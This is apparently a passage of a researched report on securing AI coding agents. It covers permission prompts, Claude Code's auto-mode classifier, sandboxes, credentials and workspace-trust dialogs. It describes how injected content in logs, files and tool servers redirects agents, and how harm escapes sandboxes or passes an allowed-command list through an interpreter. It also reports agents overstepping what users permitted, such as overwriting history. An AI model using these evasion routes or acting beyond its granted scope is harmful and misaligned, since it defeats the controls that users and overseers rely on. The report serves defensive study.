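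Users rarely reject permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an acceptance rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%. Most of the prompts were probably for harmless commands, so these figures alone don't show that users are careless.

An experiment in the August post is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The published totals give this breakdown:

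| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped only six more than the classifier alone.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the experiment probably understates how careful developers are. Anthropic also published it to justify a new default. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

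Many users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

Even a careful reader can miss harm that builds up over many actions. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a planted log entry that leads an agent to restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is allowed, but together they keep the service offline. The paper's system enforces limits stated in the user's request, such as a named recipient. It also counts the agent's tool calls, changes and tokens, and makes the agent reconsider when a count exceeds the 95th percentile for similar harmless tasks. On the hardest of four benchmarks, the system reduced attack success from 38.7% to 16.5% without lowering task completion. On the other three, attack success with the system was 1.4% or less.

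### Approval by a classifier

Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. According to Anthropic, it handles actions as follows:

1. Actions that only read, and actions covered by the user's own narrow rules, go ahead.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead.
3. The classifier, itself a language model, judges everything else, including commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.
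4. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own explanations. Hostile text on a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. But the classifier also can't trace where the agent got a value. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a search from one it made up.

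Published error rates vary enormously with the test. An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used tasks that deliberately left it unclear how much the user had permitted. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives its results, which appear in the last row:

| Dangerous actions | Cases | Share that auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to steal data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
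| Clearly dangerous commands from the study of testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions in which an agent had gone too far | 52 | 17% |
| Actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 128 scenarios | 81% |

The tests used different versions of auto mode, and with only 52 cases, the true rate behind the 17% could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Still, auto mode did worst where the danger depended on what the user had permitted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a request to clean up a pull request doesn't obviously permit the agent to overwrite its history.

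The 81% also reflects a design choice. The classifier doesn't check edits inside the project, and many of the risky actions were such edits. Anthropic exempts them because developers can review them through version control. That is reasonable for source code that somebody reads before running it, but less so for a file that another program loads automatically.

The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off permission prompts, but arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully.

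Trajectory Labs tested auto mode against prompt injection for Anthropic, running each of 72 scenarios ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but without it an average of only 0.09% succeeded, or about two in 2,160, so there was almost nothing for the classifier to stop. Codex's automatic reviewer cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attackers had optimised their text against an older Claude model and did not adapt it to the classifier or the Codex reviewer.

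### Sandboxes and network limits

In a sandbox, the operating system restricts which files and network addresses a process can use. These restrictions apply whatever the model outputs and don't depend on anyone's judgement of an action.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, measured what such controls achieve and what they cost. They ran six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, on 23 programming tasks with hostile material planted in the project or its tools. All six used the same model, GLM-5.2. For each control, the researchers compared runs with it on and off, and programs checked how many of the attacker's effects occurred and how many of the user's requirements the agent met:

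| Control | Attacker's effects, off | Attacker's effects, on | User's requirements, off | User's requirements, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of permission requests | 95.6% | 29.2% | 95.4% | 77.1% |
| No unapproved network access | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| File access limited to permitted folders | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
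| Project folder marked as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80.0% |

Each control was tested on different tasks, so the results in the table can't be used to rank them. The reviewer in the first row was another language model, so its result is weak evidence of how well people would do.

Network limits were effective, but they also blocked some of the user's work, because the work and the attack often needed the same connection. In one task, the agent had to install a package from a registry, and the installation also sent data to the attacker. Blocking the network stopped both. Allowing connections only to approved sites keeps more tasks working but can still let data out, as Meged showed with one of the sites that Claude Code trusted by default.

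The list of allowed commands did not prevent half of the attacker's effects. In one run, the harness blocked a hostile program, but the agent then ran it through an interpreter on the list.

The average for file access doesn't show an even larger difference between products. In Codex, a sandbox that confines writing to the project cut the attacker's effects from 40 of 40 to none. In Claude Code, the tested setting made no difference, with 39 of 40 either way. Users therefore can't judge a control by its name, and many don't have it on. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 40 coding agents and confirmed 175 protections, not counting automatic approval, which removes one. Of these, 83 were off by default.

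### How harm leaves a sandbox in a file

A sandbox can work perfectly and still let harm out:

1. The agent, or a package it runs, has permission to write in the project folder, since it couldn't do its job otherwise.
2. Hostile text leads it to change a file there, such as an instruction file, a build script or a list of automated tasks.
3. The sandboxed process ends without having broken any rule.
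4. Later, a process outside the sandbox reads the file and acts on it with more rights. This may be the developer's editor, a new agent session or a release job.

The file was AGENTS.md in NVIDIA's experiment and a cached package in Clinejection. Biba's rule would forbid such a write because trusted programs rely on the file. Sandboxes usually allow or block writes based on location instead, and the permitted folder contains both the harmless source file and the instruction file.

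Making instruction and settings files read-only helps, but a software project contains many other files that programs will run, including its tests. It is safer to have the agent work on a disposable copy and have a person review the changes before anything outside the sandbox uses them. The review has to cover every changed file, including those that people don't usually think of as code.

The program around a sandbox can also have faults. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's source code, including some about missing or incomplete confinement.

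### Short-lived and narrow credentials

Credentials determine what an attacker can do after manipulating an agent or stealing a key. Cline's case shows the benefits of limiting both their permissions and their lifetime. If its tokens for test releases had been unable to publish production releases, the thief could have done much less with the ones stolen from the nightly job. If the exposed token had expired when its job ended, deleting the wrong token on 9 February would not have left the exposed one usable eight days later.

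Neither restriction stops an agent from misusing a valid credential during the job. An agent allowed to edit one repository for ten minutes can still make a malicious edit to it in that time.

### What a trust dialog covers

In April 2026, the security company Adversa AI compared the workspace-trust dialogs of four command-line agents. All four start the tool servers listed in a project once the user accepts the folder, and in all four the preselected answer is yes. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes what the user is told:

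| Agent | Mentions tool servers | Lists them by name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | No | No |

According to its dialog, Claude Code would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". A tool server has all the user's rights, so it can also read files elsewhere on the computer. It starts before the model has done anything. An earlier version of the dialog warned about such servers and let users trust the folder with the servers disabled, but Anthropic removed that option, as Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* notes.

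Anthropic's Claude Code shows a second warning, in red and with exit preselected, if a project's settings try to turn off permission prompts. It shows no second warning when a project approves its own tool servers in advance, although those servers can do more damage without any help from the model.

An unattended run shows no dialog asking for consent. Anthropic's GitHub action for Claude Code enables the project's tool servers automatically, so running it on a stranger's pull request can start a program the stranger chose. The only person who has consented to this, in a sense, is whoever set up the workflow.

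Declining to trust a folder gives only partial protection. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Gemini CLI refused to start in an untrusted folder, which was safe but prevented it from doing any work. The other four agents completed all their tasks, but about half of the attacker's effects still occurred.

Companies can set limits through managed settings, which an administrator controls and which override anything in the project folder. Adversa AI recommends these settings, and Soldani (2026) notes in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that users can't unset them either.

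### Does accepting a folder mean accepting its contents?

Anthropic declined Adversa AI's report. In its view, a user who trusts a folder has consented to the project's whole configuration, so the boundary is working as designed if programs start afterwards. This explains why Anthropic responded differently to Check Point, whose two CVEs involved programs that started or keys that leaked before the user accepted the trust dialog. In March 2026, Anthropic also fixed a flaw that let a project's settings skip the dialog. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may set the boundary there, but argues that consent isn't informed if the dialog doesn't mention what will run.

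The disagreement is sharper over changes made after a user has trusted a folder. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes how Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI recorded that the user had trusted the folder, but not what was in it. A colleague, or someone with a colleague's stolen password, could change the project's tool servers months later, and the changed servers would start without a prompt. In Codex, the project's configuration could also change the sandbox and approval settings, so an outdated approval could weaken those controls.

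Mindgard reported this to all three vendors in February 2026, and none treated it as a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that trusting a workspace includes trusting its future contents, which users should check through normal code review. OpenAI warned that more prompts would cause approval fatigue, especially if several tools each showed one for the same change. Google called the behaviour intended.

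The vendors have a good argument against asking again about configuration, and it doesn't depend on fatigue. A colleague who can change a tool-server entry can usually also change the test script, which the agent will run anyway, so another prompt would not make a hostile colleague harmless. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it told NVIDIA that a malicious dependency was already a compromise, though it redesigned its own workflow after Novee's report.

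But it would close the easiest route. A sandbox can confine the test script, but the tool server starts outside the sandbox as soon as the developer opens the agent. Mindgard adds that reviewers can easily miss a one-word change to a settings file among forty changed files, and that people who join a project in July inherit an approval given in January.

Anthropic's figures suggest that prompt fatigue affects some dialogs more than others. Users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security, but they evidently read them. If Mindgard is right that executable configuration rarely changes, a prompt shown only after such a change would be closer in frequency to a plan than to a permission prompt. Mindgard gives no figures for how often it changes, but prompting again is feasible, since Cursor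 and VS Code already do it. Codex computes a fingerprint of the project's configuration, which it could compare with that of the configuration the user approved.

### What official guidance asks for

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sets out their recommendations, which are advice and not law. Several bear directly on these controls:

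- **Approval:** designers or operators decide when a person must approve an action, and the agent doesn't. The agencies want approval where an error would be costly, such as for outgoing network traffic, system resets and the deletion of important records.
- **Credentials:** agents should get the least access a task requires, with credentials that expire when the job is complete. They must not be able to change their own privileges.
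- **Isolation:** operators should separate high-risk agents from other systems and prevent agents from writing to the logs that record their actions.
- **Tools:** agents should use only approved tools in approved versions, with descriptions in a standard format that avoids persuasive language.

Asking for approval only at high-impact steps fits the evidence that people stop reading frequent prompts. The agencies also suggest a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, which resembles auto mode, but not as a substitute for a person when the impact is high. Anthropic, too, still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

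The guidance's reasoning supports the researchers in the dispute over trusted folders, but doesn't settle it. It recommends checking authorisation at each request, because an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision if a system checks permissions only at startup. A folder that is approved once and never checked again has the same weakness.

For threat modelling, the agencies refer readers to lists by MITRE and by OWASP, a non-profit security organisation. They caution that OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE's catalogue focus on language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. Their further reading includes OWASP's 2026 top ten for agentic applications. They also recommend aligning an agent's controls with NIST's zero-trust architecture, under which a system doesn't trust a request merely because of where it comes from.

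Their broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this for individuals in August. A coding agent that runs with all the permissions of a developer's account, or in a job that can publish software, is well outside that limit.
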